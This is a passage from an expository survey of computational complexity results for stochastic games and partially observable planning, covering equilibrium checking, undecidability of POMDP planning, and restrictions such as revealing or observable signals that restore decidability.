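Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, objects that this definition counts opponents who would sacrifice their own reward to hurt the first team. In Allen's version, the first team needs a positive expected reward only when the second team has one too. This version is also NEXP^NP-complete, for teams of any size, so excluding such opponents does not make the problem easier.

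### Checking an equilibrium

When players' interests are neither identical nor directly opposed, the claim to verify is often that their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Checking this means solving the problem each player faces when the others' strategies are fixed. If the players see the state and the others' strategies depend only on it, that problem is an MDP. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, note that a player then gains nothing by remembering the past. With three players, 1,000 states and 10 actions per player, a table of upper bounds for each player reduces the check to 30,000 Bellman inequalities.

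If players cannot see the state, each best-response problem is a POMDP. For a fixed number of steps, deciding whether a player can gain by deviating is PSPACE-complete, even if all the other players have only one action. A proposed equilibrium can therefore have a short description but no short proof that it is an equilibrium, unless NP equals PSPACE. Private memory can cause the same difficulty even when the environment's state is visible, because a player may not know what the others remember.

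Finding an equilibrium in a visible environment appears to be much harder than checking one. The relevant class, PPAD, contains search problems whose solutions lie at the end of a path through an exponentially large graph. Each step is easy to compute and a solution is easy to recognise, but no known polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in the class. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that finding an approximate equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state is PPAD-complete. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, show that this search is PPAD-hard even when only one player moves at each state. Such a turn-based game is easy to solve backwards from the end if it has a fixed number of steps.

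Letting the players coordinate does not always make it easier to find an equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a trusted device recommends a joint action at each step, and no player gains by deciding at the start to ignore it. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium in a single-round game. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-hard in two-player stochastic games if the recommendations may depend only on the current state. If the recommendations may also depend on the step number, working backwards from a distant horizon finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

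Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* that the state-only version stays PPAD-complete even if one player controls all the transitions. In that setting, an efficient search method exists if the device draws a random seed at the start and uses it in all later recommendations.

Deciding whether an equilibrium with particular payoffs exists is harder still. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak ask whether a game has an equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability 1. If each strategy must fix one move per vertex, the problem is NP-complete, with the lists of moves as the certificate. If deterministic strategies may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide it, even though all players see the state.

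The proof encodes a computer that has two counters and can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or test whether it is zero. Player 0 represents a counter's value by how many times a strategy is willing to repeat a particular move. Two other players will leave the game unless their chances of winning are at least 1/3 and 1/6, and the game makes these chances add up to exactly 1/2. In an equilibrium where player 0 always wins, neither may leave, so both chances must have exactly these values. For an instruction that changes a counter from c to c′, this condition becomes

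1/4 − 2^(−(c + 5)) + 2^(−(c′ + 4)) = 1/4.

The equation holds only if c′ = c + 1. For example, if c is 3, the subtracted term is 1/256, so c′ must be 4. The other players' incentives thus force player 0 to carry out the computation correctly, and the required equilibrium exists exactly when the computation runs forever.

No algorithm can always confirm that a computation runs forever when it does, so some of these equilibria have no finite certificate that a general checker could accept. If the strategies must have finite memory, however, a program can try every combination of strategies and check each one by solving MDPs. It eventually finds an equilibrium if there is one, but the search time has no computable bound.

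Ummels and Wojtczak's *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) extended the undecidability result to randomised strategies. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) explains that randomised strategies make the problem undecidable for games with more general payoffs, even without chance in the environment. The same reduction, with some refinements, covers equilibria that must also hold after every possible history.

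The encoding depends on exact equalities between probabilities, so allowing a margin of error changes the complexity. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do. Whether such a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is undecidable, even for ten players. The paper gives an exponential-time algorithm for distinguishing games that have such an equilibrium from games that don't have even an approximate one near the range. The algorithm works because play rarely lasts very long, so the players can switch to memoryless strategies after a certain number of steps with little effect on their payoffs. The approximate problem is still PSPACE-hard.

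### What the hardness results rule out

These results affect algorithms and certificates differently. The last column of the table applies both to certificates for all yes-instances and to certificates for all no-instances.

| The problem is | Examples | Polynomial-time algorithm | Short certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE-hard | Finite-horizon POMDPs | Only if P = PSPACE | Only if NP = PSPACE |
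| EXPTIME-hard | Succinct MDPs without a step limit; almost-sure winning in POMDPs | Impossible | Only if NP = EXPTIME |
| NEXP-hard | Dec-POMDPs; competing teams | Impossible | Impossible |
| Undecidable | Equilibria with required payoffs | Impossible | Impossible |

EXPTIME-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms without any unproven assumption, but it leaves open whether there are short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that NP differs from EXPTIME, which would rule these out too, but nobody has proved it.

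If a NEXP-hard problem had certificates for its yes-instances, NP would equal NEXP. A theorem similar to the one that separates P from EXPTIME rules this out. It shows that machines that can guess and check solve strictly more problems in exponential time than in polynomial time. Certificates for no-instances are also impossible. They would put NEXP, and therefore EXPTIME, in coNP. Reversing the answers of an EXPTIME problem gives another EXPTIME problem, so EXPTIME would also be in NP. Since NEXP would be in coNP, which is contained in EXPTIME, NEXP would again be in NP.

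No certificate format can therefore cover every true claim about what a team whose members receive separate signals can achieve. Questioning several provers who cannot communicate can still work, and the environment in the tiling proof tests its two agents in much the same way.

Many individual claims nevertheless have short proofs. If each agent in a two-player tiger problem uses five memory states, the tiger's position and the agents' memories have 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 combinations, so 50 linear equations give the exact value of their joint strategy. That value is a lower bound on what the team can achieve. For an upper bound, a checker can analyse an easier problem in which the agents see the state, since a team that can ignore extra information never does worse by having it. The Bellman inequalities then provide a certificate, but the bound may be loose. In a single round of the one-player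 tiger problem, a player who sees the tiger earns 10. This bound refutes a claim that some strategy earns 11, but it can't refute a claim of 6, which is also false because the best possible value is about 5.2.

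## Planning problems that no algorithm decides

The decidable problems about hidden states in the previous sections all limited the number of steps, bounded the player's memory, or required a success probability of exactly 1. Without such a restriction, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some strategy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. The longer *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) answered a question about infinite-horizon POMDPs that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987. The proof treats planning as a verification problem, in which a plan succeeds only if a randomised checker with very little memory accepts it as evidence that a certain computation halts.

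### Plans for a player who sees nothing

The problem is undecidable even for players who receive no signals. A POMDP of this kind is called a probabilistic finite automaton, a model that Rabin introduced in 1963. For each action a, a matrix M(a) lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The player can only follow a fixed list of actions, known as a word. Let π be the row of starting probabilities, and let f be a column with a 1 for each goal state and a 0 for every other state. After the word a₁a₂…aₙ, the player is in a goal state with probability

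π · M(a₁) · M(a₂) · … · M(aₙ) · f.

A probabilistic automaton accepts each word with some probability. The emptiness problem is to decide whether it accepts at least one word with probability above a threshold such as 1/2.

*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives an example with three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. The actions are 0 and 1. Either one leaves the player at the start with probability 1/2. Otherwise, 1 leads to the goal and 0 to the dead end. The automaton accepts the word 101 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary. It accepts 1, 11 and 111 with probabilities 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Adding more 1s brings the probability as close to 1 as we like, so the automaton's value is 1, but no finite word reaches it.

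If the input limits the length of the word, deciding whether no word succeeds with high enough probability is only coNP-complete, as Condon explains in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems*. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable even for small automata. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) constructs an automaton with 11 states and 53 actions in which only the starting probabilities vary. No algorithm can decide for every choice of these probabilities whether some word succeeds with probability above 1/4. Unlike the hardness results in earlier sections, this result does not need models that grow with the problem.

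Rote credits Nasu and Honda with the earliest undecidability proof, from 1969, although most later papers attribute it to a textbook by Paz. Madani and colleagues relied on a different proof, which Condon and Lipton found in 1989.

### A plan that writes out a computation

The proof in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 2005), a later version of the 1989 paper, starts from a computer with two counters, like the one that Ummels and Wojtczak encoded in equilibria. Such a computer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can always tell whether it will halt. The player must repeatedly write out a complete run of the computer, one symbol per action. If the computer halts, the player can write a correct transcript of its run. If it never halts, every finished transcript contains an error, which the environment must detect.

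The player writes each counter as a row of symbols, so a step with the counters at 3 and 2 and the computer in state q appears as 00011q. The environment needs only a few states to check that the counters start at zero, that the computer changes state according to its rules and that the run ends in a halting state. But it cannot keep track of a counter's value, which may be larger than any number it can store.

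Suppose a counter should stay the same from one step to the next, and the player writes i symbols and then j symbols. In Rote's version of the proof, the environment compares the two rows by flipping four coins as it reads them:

| Coin | Number of flips | If i = j = 16 | If i = 10 and j = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2i | 32 | 20 |
| Orange | 2j | 32 | 44 |
| Blue | i + j | 32 | 32 |
| Green | i + j | 32 | 32 |

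For each coin, the environment stores only whether every flip so far has been heads. If this is true of the red or orange coin but of neither the blue nor the green, the result is "different". If it is true of the blue or green coin but of neither the red nor the orange, the result is "same". Usually every coin has landed tails at least once, and the comparison is undecided.

When i and j are equal, all the coins have the same number of flips, so the two results are equally likely. With 10 and 22 symbols, the red coin has a perfect record with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The chance of a perfect record for the blue or green coin is about 2^(−31), so "different" is about 2,000 times as likely as "same". An advantage this large requires i and j to differ by at least 12. The environment therefore also tracks i − j modulo 12, and returns "different" at once if the remainder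 is not zero.

A run of m steps requires 2m comparisons. If they all return "same", the environment counts the transcript as correct, and if they all return "different", it counts it as incorrect. Otherwise it ignores the transcript and reads the next one. A true transcript is equally likely to receive either verdict, but a single error makes "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct". The player wins at the first "correct" verdict and loses after ten "incorrect" ones.

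A player who keeps repeating a true transcript receives ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row with probability 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. If the computer never halts, each verdict is "correct" with probability at most 1/2,049, so the player wins with probability below 0.5%. The player can therefore win with probability above 99% if the computer halts, but no strategy gives the player a 1% chance or more if it does not. An algorithm that solved the planning problem would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

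Verdicts are so rare that the player needs a very long plan. Rote estimates that a computation of m steps requires about 5 · 4^(m²) copies of the transcript, or about 8 × 10^60 for ten steps.

In this proof, the environment is the verifier in an interactive proof and the plan is the untrusted prover. Condon and Lipton point out that the plan "can cheat" by changing the transcript from one copy to the next, so the automaton has to check every copy. They prove that a verifier with a fixed amount of memory can confirm any true claim that a computation halts, so planning for this kind of verification is at least as hard as the halting problem.

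The proof depends on hiding the coin flips from the player. If the player could see them, the game would be an MDP, and linear programming could solve it. Condon uses this fact to show that verifiers with logarithmic memory that reveal their coin flips can handle only problems in P.

The proof also depends on letting the verifier run forever. If the computer never halts, the player can keep writing out its true run, and the environment will never find an error or reach the end of a transcript. Condon and Lipton show that a verifier that must halt with high probability, whatever the prover does, will do so within a doubly exponential number of steps. A computer could then, in principle, try every strategy of that length, so the problem is decidable.

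### Why approximation is impossible too

An algorithm that estimated the best probability of success to within 0.4 could tell 99% from 1%, so it would solve the halting problem. If we replace the numbers 12 and 10 in the test with larger ones, the two probabilities get as close to 100% and 0% as we like. Even very rough approximation is therefore undecidable for planning without a step limit.

Other proofs of undecidability do not produce this gap directly. One starts from Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of strings, the task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that joining the first string of each pair gives the same result as joining the second strings. For the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), choosing pairs 1, 3, 2 and 3 gives 101110011 both times. No algorithm can determine for every list whether such a sequence exists.

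Fijalkow turns this into a question about an automaton. Half the time, the automaton accepts with a probability equal to the upper text read as a binary fraction, as in the three-state example. The rest of the time, it accepts with probability 1 minus the value of the lower text. With a small adjustment to ensure that different texts have different values, the total acceptance probability is exactly 1/2 if and only if the texts match. If they first differ at the 50th digit, the total may differ from 1/2 by less than 10^(−15), so an approximate answer would not help detect the mismatch.

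But a player with unlimited time can turn even a tiny advantage into an almost certain win. Fijalkow shows this with a game in which each round places the player on the left or the right with equal probability. The player then submits a word n times to an automaton that accepts it with probability x. The player wins if they are on the left and the automaton accepts every time, and loses if they are on the right and it rejects every time. Otherwise, a new round starts.

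With x = 0.6 and n = 20, a round survives on the left with probability 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000, and on the right with probability 0.4^20, or about 1 in 91 million. A player who can repeat the round enough times wins with probability about 99.97%. If the automaton accepts no word with probability above 1/2, the player cannot win with probability above 1/2. Deciding whether a value is 1 or at most 1/2 is therefore as hard as the emptiness problem.

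This result also shows that a small change in the wording of a goal can make a problem undecidable. An algorithm that tracks belief supports can decide whether a player can reach a target with probability exactly 1, but no algorithm can decide whether the player can get arbitrarily close to 1. In the example with x = 0.6, every plan that can win also has some chance of losing, though the player can make that chance as small as they like.

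### Which objectives are undecidable

The result carries over to rewards. Suppose the player stays at the goal after reaching it. If the player earns 1 on first reaching the goal, the expected total reward equals the probability of success. If the player earns 1 for every step spent there, the expected long-run average reward equals the same probability. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* that both objectives are undecidable even for players without signals, whether the value must reach the threshold or exceed it. POMDPs are a special case of POSGs and Dec-POMDPs, so these problems are undecidable for those models as well.

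*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) shows that no algorithm can always decide whether there is a strategy whose long-run average reward exceeds 1/2 with probability 1. If the average must be exactly 1 and the strategy must have finite memory, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

For discounted rewards, suppose the player can stop at any time and is rewarded only then, with 1 at the goal and −1 anywhere else. Stopping after a word of n actions that the automaton accepts with probability p earns γ^n · (2p − 1) on average, and never stopping earns 0. So some strategy earns more than 0 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, which makes the "more than" question undecidable. The construction does not settle the "at least" question, because the player can always earn 0 by never stopping. Latha and colleagues list that question as open.

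Madani and colleagues also cover state avoidance, in which the player tries to stay out of bad states forever. To see why this is undecidable, we can replace the discount with a coin that ends the game with probability 1/2 before each action. When the coin ends the game, the player goes to a safe state or a bad one with equal probability. If the player stops after n actions, the goal leads to the safe state and every other state leads to the bad one. Let p be the probability that those n actions would reach the goal without the coin. The probability of avoiding the bad state is then 1/2 + 2^(−n) · (p − 1/2), which is above 1/2 exactly when p is.

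The best probability of avoidance can at least be approximated, which follows from Condon and Lipton's analysis of verifiers that must halt. For the set of states that are possible at a given point, either some plan keeps the player safe forever, whichever of them is the actual state, or every plan carries at least a fixed risk of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps. Almost all of the unavoidable risk therefore occurs within a computable number of steps, and an algorithm can ignore what happens later. For ten states, the bound is more than 10^3,000 steps, so the method is of no practical use.

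| Objective without a step limit | Exact threshold | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Total reward without a discount | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Avoiding bad states | Undecidable for "more than" | Computable |
| Discounted reward | Undecidable for "more than", open for "at least" | Computable |

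### Finite proofs of "yes" but not of "no"

Only a yes answer is guaranteed to have a finite proof that can be checked. Suppose some strategy reaches a goal with probability 0.53 and the threshold is 0.5. The probability of reaching the goal within N steps rises towards 0.53 as N grows, so it exceeds 0.5 for some N. The first N steps of the strategy form a finite plan that beats the threshold, and a checker can confirm this by calculating the plan's probability of success. For a word in Rote's 11-state automaton, this takes at most 121 multiplications per action.

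A program that tries all plans in order of length will therefore eventually find a good one if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes. Problems like this are called semidecidable. The search depends on the "more than" in the question, because some probabilities can be reached only by an infinite plan. In Fijalkow's three-state example, choosing action 1 forever reaches the goal with probability 1, but no finite plan does.

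No computable function of the POMDP's size can bound the length of the shortest good plan. With such a bound, a program could decide the problem by trying every plan up to that length and answering "no" if they all failed. Writing plans more compactly does not produce a computable bound either. In the earlier example, a loop that repeats one transcript forever can replace the 8 × 10^60 copies, and a checker can evaluate the loop by solving linear equations. But the transcript must still be as long as the computation, and the running times of halting programs have no computable bound.

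These certificates are therefore finite but may be too long for a polynomial-time checker to read. The checker could still confirm every correct "yes" answer by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement.

For any proof checker that never accepts a false claim, some true claims of the form "no strategy beats this threshold" have no finite proof that the checker accepts, however much time it has. Otherwise, a program could search at the same time for a plan that beats the threshold and for a proof that none exists. One of the searches would always succeed, so the program would decide an undecidable problem.

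For example, Condon and Lipton's construction can turn a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory into a POMDP. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, and every plan for the POMDP succeeds with probability below 1%. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem then implies that the axioms cannot prove this bound. With Rote's construction, the claim concerns a POMDP with only 11 states and a threshold of 1/4.

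Many individual "no" claims can be proved, for example with the upper bound obtained by letting the player see the state. Some restricted classes of POMDPs can also be decided by an algorithm in every case.

### What discounting changes

Unlimited time allows a player to build up a tiny advantage by repetition, but a discount makes later repetitions worth less and less. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, everything after the first N steps is worth at most

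γ^N · R / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.95, the rewards are between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Then 0.95^N · 20 must be at most 0.1, so N must be at least 104. An algorithm can solve the 104-step problem and ignore all later rewards. The result will be at most 0.1 too low.

The horizon is short, but a full plan may still be enormous. With two possible observations per step, it is a tree with 2^104 − 1 nodes, or about 2 × 10^31. Discount factors closer to 1 make it even larger:

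| Discount factor | Steps needed for an error of 0.1 | Nodes in a full plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 0.95 | 104 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 10^207 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 10^2,771 |

With two actions, the polynomial-memory algorithm for finite-horizon POMDPs would still have to explore about 4 × 10^62 histories of 104 steps, even though it does not need to store the tree. Discounting makes approximation decidable, but not practical in the worst case.

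Some problems, such as the repeating tiger problem, are much easier. With a discount factor of 0.75 and rewards and penalties of at most 100, planning 29 steps ahead keeps the error within 0.1. A full plan of that length would have more than 500 million nodes. But opposite signals cancel, so at most 59 different beliefs can occur, and a program that works backwards from the last step has to consider fewer than 2,000 combinations of belief and remaining steps.

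Discounting also restores finite proofs for most "no" answers. An algorithm can compare the value with a threshold by computing an interval that contains the value, then lengthening the horizon to shrink the interval until the threshold lies outside it. The algorithm eventually stops unless the value exactly equals the threshold. The undecidability proof relies on this exception, because the best discounted reward is exactly 0 when the automaton accepts no word with probability above 1/2. When it does accept such a word, the reward may be only slightly above 0. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a word of 1,000 actions that succeeds 99% of the time earns about 5 × 10^(−23).

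Even with discounting, planning can be undecidable under other measures of performance. Latha and colleagues study the conditional value at risk, the average over a given share of the worst outcomes. Suppose the player earns a reward of 1 on reaching a goal, and the measure covers the worst 10% of outcomes. This average is positive exactly when the player reaches the goal with probability above 90%, because the worst 10% then includes some successes. Discounting makes late successes worth less but never reduces them to zero. Therefore, no algorithm can decide in general whether some strategy makes the measure positive, although its best value can be approximated to any accuracy.

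## Restrictions that make hidden-state planning decidable

The undecidability proofs use environments that keep making random choices the player never learns about. If uncertainty cannot build up this way, many questions that are undecidable for POMDPs in general become decidable. Several known conditions prevent the build-up, but most of the resulting algorithms take exponential time, and few of the conditions also provide short certificates.

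### Signals that reveal the state

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the player learns the exact state from time to time. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every strategy, the belief support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. It is strongly revealing if, whenever an action can lead to a state, it can do so with a signal that only that state produces. Strong revelation implies weak revelation.

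In the strongly revealing version of the tiger problem, listening points to the correct side 80% of the time and to the wrong side 15% of the time. The other 5% of the time, an unmistakable signal gives the tiger's position. No strategy finds the safe door with probability 1 in the original problem, but in this version the player can wait for the unmistakable signal, which takes 20 listens on average.

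Revelations matter because tracking only the belief support can give wrong answers for objectives about infinite runs. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 1/2 at each step, never recovers and sends no signals. The objective is that it works infinitely often. The support stays {working, broken} forever, so an algorithm that uses only supports may treat "working" as a state that keeps recurring, although the machine is certain to break. If each step also has a 1% chance of revealing the machine's condition, the support eventually becomes {broken}, and the algorithm gives the right answer.

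When the support is a single state, it determines the belief, so each revelation returns the player to one of finitely many beliefs. If the strategy depends only on the support, anything that can happen after a recurring revelation will happen infinitely often, so a player who keeps returning to a support also keeps visiting every state in it. Belly and colleagues use parity objectives, in which each state has a number and the largest number that occurs infinitely often must be even. They give each support the largest number among its states and solve the resulting MDP.

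This method works for every parity objective in strongly revealing POMDPs. In weakly revealing POMDPs, it works if the objective uses only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which is enough to express "visit the charger infinitely often" or "eventually stay out of the corridor forever". Both problems are EXPTIME-complete.

With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the problem is undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs. A repeating tiger game without unmistakable signals shows that the MDP of supports can miss a winning strategy. After opening a door, the player returns to a lobby, and each listen also has a 1% chance of sending the player back there early. The player always recognises the lobby, so the game is weakly revealing. The player must find the reward infinitely often and the tiger only finitely often. One winning strategy is to wait for a lead of one before opening the first door, two before the second,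 and so on. The chances of a mistake shrink so fast that the expected number of tigers over the infinite game is about 0.19. But the support is the same before every opening, so the MDP of supports has no winning strategy. Belly and colleagues prove undecidability by replacing the listening with a blind automaton. The player can then win exactly when some words reach the automaton's goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, which no algorithm can decide.

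Belly and colleagues prove that two-player games with hidden states remain undecidable, even with strong revelation, when the objective is to eventually avoid certain states forever.

### Approximate values and long-run averages

*Revealing POMDPs* extends the results for strong revelation to success probabilities below 1. It gives an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the best probability of meeting any parity objective, and shows that an optimal strategy always exists. For reaching a target, the proof uses "reliable" actions, which do not lower the best achievable probability. A player who chooses among these at random will eventually learn either that they have reached the target or that they no longer can, so this strategy is optimal. The probability that play is still undecided shrinks at a known rate, so an algorithm can ignore what happens after a certain number of steps.

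*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, September 2026) proved that approximating the best long-run average reward in strongly revealing POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete. The algorithm finds sets of supports in which the player can stay forever. Within such a set, the best average does not depend on the starting point, because a player who starts in a bad position can wait for a revelation and then travel to a better one, and the lost time does not affect the long-run average. The algorithm then replaces staying in the set with a single random step. If the best average there is 0.7, a player who commits to the set reaches an artificial goal with probability 0.7. This turns the problem into one of reaching a goal, which *Revealing POMDPs* had already solved.

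The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a player can stay safe forever with probability 1. The player earns 1 per step until entering an unsafe state, and nothing after that. Asadi and colleagues add signals that reveal the state and random restarts from the initial state. If some strategy is always safe, it averages 1. Otherwise the restarts give every strategy endless chances to fail, so every strategy averages 0. Approximating the optimal average within any fixed error below 1/2 is therefore EXPTIME-hard.

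| Question | POMDPs in general | Strongly revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the player reach a target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | In EXPTIME |
| Can the player meet a parity objective with probability 1? | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can the player get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete for parity objectives |
| What is the best probability, approximately? | No algorithm | In EXPTIME |
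| What is the best long-run average, approximately? | No algorithm | EXPTIME-complete |

### Hidden facts that do not change

A multi-environment MDP is a set of known MDPs with the same states. The player sees the state but does not know which MDP applies. For example, a doctor may observe a patient's condition without knowing which of several models describes the disease. If each MDP has a known prior probability, this is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes.

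*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, as long as a player who knew the previous state can identify the new one from the signal. The belief support therefore never grows, and a player who learns the state knows it from then on. A single round of the tiger problem is in this class, but the repeating version is not, because no signal shows where the tiger goes after a door opens.

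For this class, an algorithm can approximate to any accuracy the best probability of reaching a target. It builds a tree of possible beliefs and maintains a lower and an upper bound on the answer. The proof that the bounds meet uses sets of supports in which the player can stay forever. If some actions in such a set produce different signals in different states, the player can repeat them to tell these states apart with any desired confidence. If not, only finitely many beliefs can occur, although the MDP of beliefs can be exponentially large even when transitions and signals are deterministic.

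*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, October 2026) analyses the case without prior probabilities, where the state may be hidden as well as the environment. Deciding whether the player can guarantee a given total reward over a fixed number of steps in the worst environment is PSPACE-complete, even if the player sees the state and only the environment is hidden.

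Bovy and colleagues show that the problem is merely NP-complete when the player receives no signals. The player may need to randomise. For example, if the tiger is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other, always opening the same door fails in one of them, but choosing by coin toss succeeds half the time in both. A certificate can therefore consist of lists of actions with a probability for each, with no more lists than there are environments. The checker computes the reward of each list in each environment. The problem is also NP-complete if all transitions and signals are deterministic.

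### When the distant past stops mattering

Asadi and colleagues also describe earlier work by Chatterjee and others on ergodic blind MDPs, where the player receives no signals and the best long-run average does not depend on the initial belief. An algorithm can approximate this average. A later result covers POMDPs with signals under a Doeblin condition, which requires beliefs to undergo a kind of uniform reset.

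Suppose that every action in a blind MDP has at least a 1% chance of resetting the environment to a state drawn from a fixed distribution. Anything that happened more than 1,000 steps ago then affects the current belief by at most 0.004%, so an algorithm can ignore all but the last 1,000 actions. With two actions, there are still 2^1,000 such sequences. The condition also excludes environments where the player can get stuck forever in a goal or a dead end.

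Informative signals can make the past irrelevant without any condition on how the state changes. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′, the signal probabilities under b and b′ are at least γ times as far apart as the beliefs themselves. Sounds that are right 85% of the time satisfy this with γ = 0.7. If the probability of "left" is 0.9 under one belief and 0.4 under another, the probability of a sound from the left is 0.78 under the first and 0.43 under the second. The difference of 0.35 is 0.7 times the difference of 0.5 between the beliefs.

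If two players start with different beliefs but see the same signals, their beliefs become similar at an exponential rate on average. A strategy can therefore ignore everything except the most recent actions and signals and still be nearly optimal. For S states, A actions, O signals, H steps and an error of ε, planning takes

H · (O · A)^(C · log(SH/ε) / γ⁴)

operations, where C is a constant. This is quasipolynomial when γ is fixed. The constants in the proof are huge, however, and even for γ = 0.7 would require remembering trillions of steps.

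Observability has to hold for every pair of beliefs, and computing the largest valid γ is NP-hard. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition that linear programming can check in polynomial time. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule guesses the state from the latest signal alone and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state.

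Suppose a sensor in a building with 1,000 rooms identifies the right room only 20% of the time. Over 31 steps, at least one reading is correct with probability 99.9%. The player does not know which readings are correct, so the planning algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct one occurred. This summary takes only quasipolynomially many values if ρ is fixed. The condition also covers the class that Burago and colleagues studied, in which at most m states can produce the same signal, because a random guess among those states is right with probability at least 1/m.

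### The lower bound and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), planning in observable POMDPs cannot be done much faster than in quasipolynomial time. ETH states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) grows more slowly than n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause is satisfiable.

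ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Building scientific understanding with academic communities*, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a deterministic algorithm with a formal proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. These results don't affect practical computation. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

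The lower bound therefore no longer shows that planning needs quasipolynomial time. Dobson and colleagues extend the bound to decodable POMDPs, where it fails for the same reason. The reduction behind the bound is still valid, however. It turns a formula into many rounds of the secret-clause game, in which each signal shows the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. For fixed γ, a formula with n variables becomes a POMDP of size 2^O(√n), so a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(√n). The refutation of ETH does not provide such an algorithm, since an algorithm with running time 2^(n/log n), for example, would also refute ETH.

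When signals are very weak, with γ = 1/n, the reduction produces a POMDP of polynomial size, so estimating its value to within 0.1 is NP-hard. This result does not assume ETH.

### What a designer has to provide

Strong revelation is easy to check, because a program can go through the transitions one by one, but deciding whether a POMDP is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete. Belly and colleagues describe a family of POMDPs in which a model with 32 states can run for more than a billion steps before a revelation is possible.

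Strong revelation suits sensors that sometimes fail to report but never report a wrong value, which Asadi and colleagues give as their main application. A sensor that is wrong once in a million readings does not qualify, however often it reports. The signals must also reveal the whole state at once. If thirty doors each have a sensor that reports 90% of the time, all thirty report together in about 4% of steps. If each reports half the time, this happens about once in a billion steps. The model would still be revealing, but a player who waits for certainty could wait a very long time. Decodability, by contrast, allows even sensors that are usually wrong.

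Even when a restriction makes a problem decidable, correct answers may have no short certificates, as the table shows for yes-answers. Problems with a fixed number of steps are decidable without any restriction, but restrictions can make their answers easier to certify.

| Restriction | Problem | Complexity | Short certificates for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly revealing | Parity objective with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | Only if NP = EXPTIME |
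| Strongly revealing | Exact threshold, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Only if NP = PSPACE |
| Signals show the state or nothing, with known probabilities | Exact threshold, fixed number of steps | NP-complete | Yes |
| Several environments, state visible | Worst-case threshold, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Only if NP = PSPACE |
| Several environments, no signals | Worst-case threshold, fixed number of steps | NP-complete | Yes |

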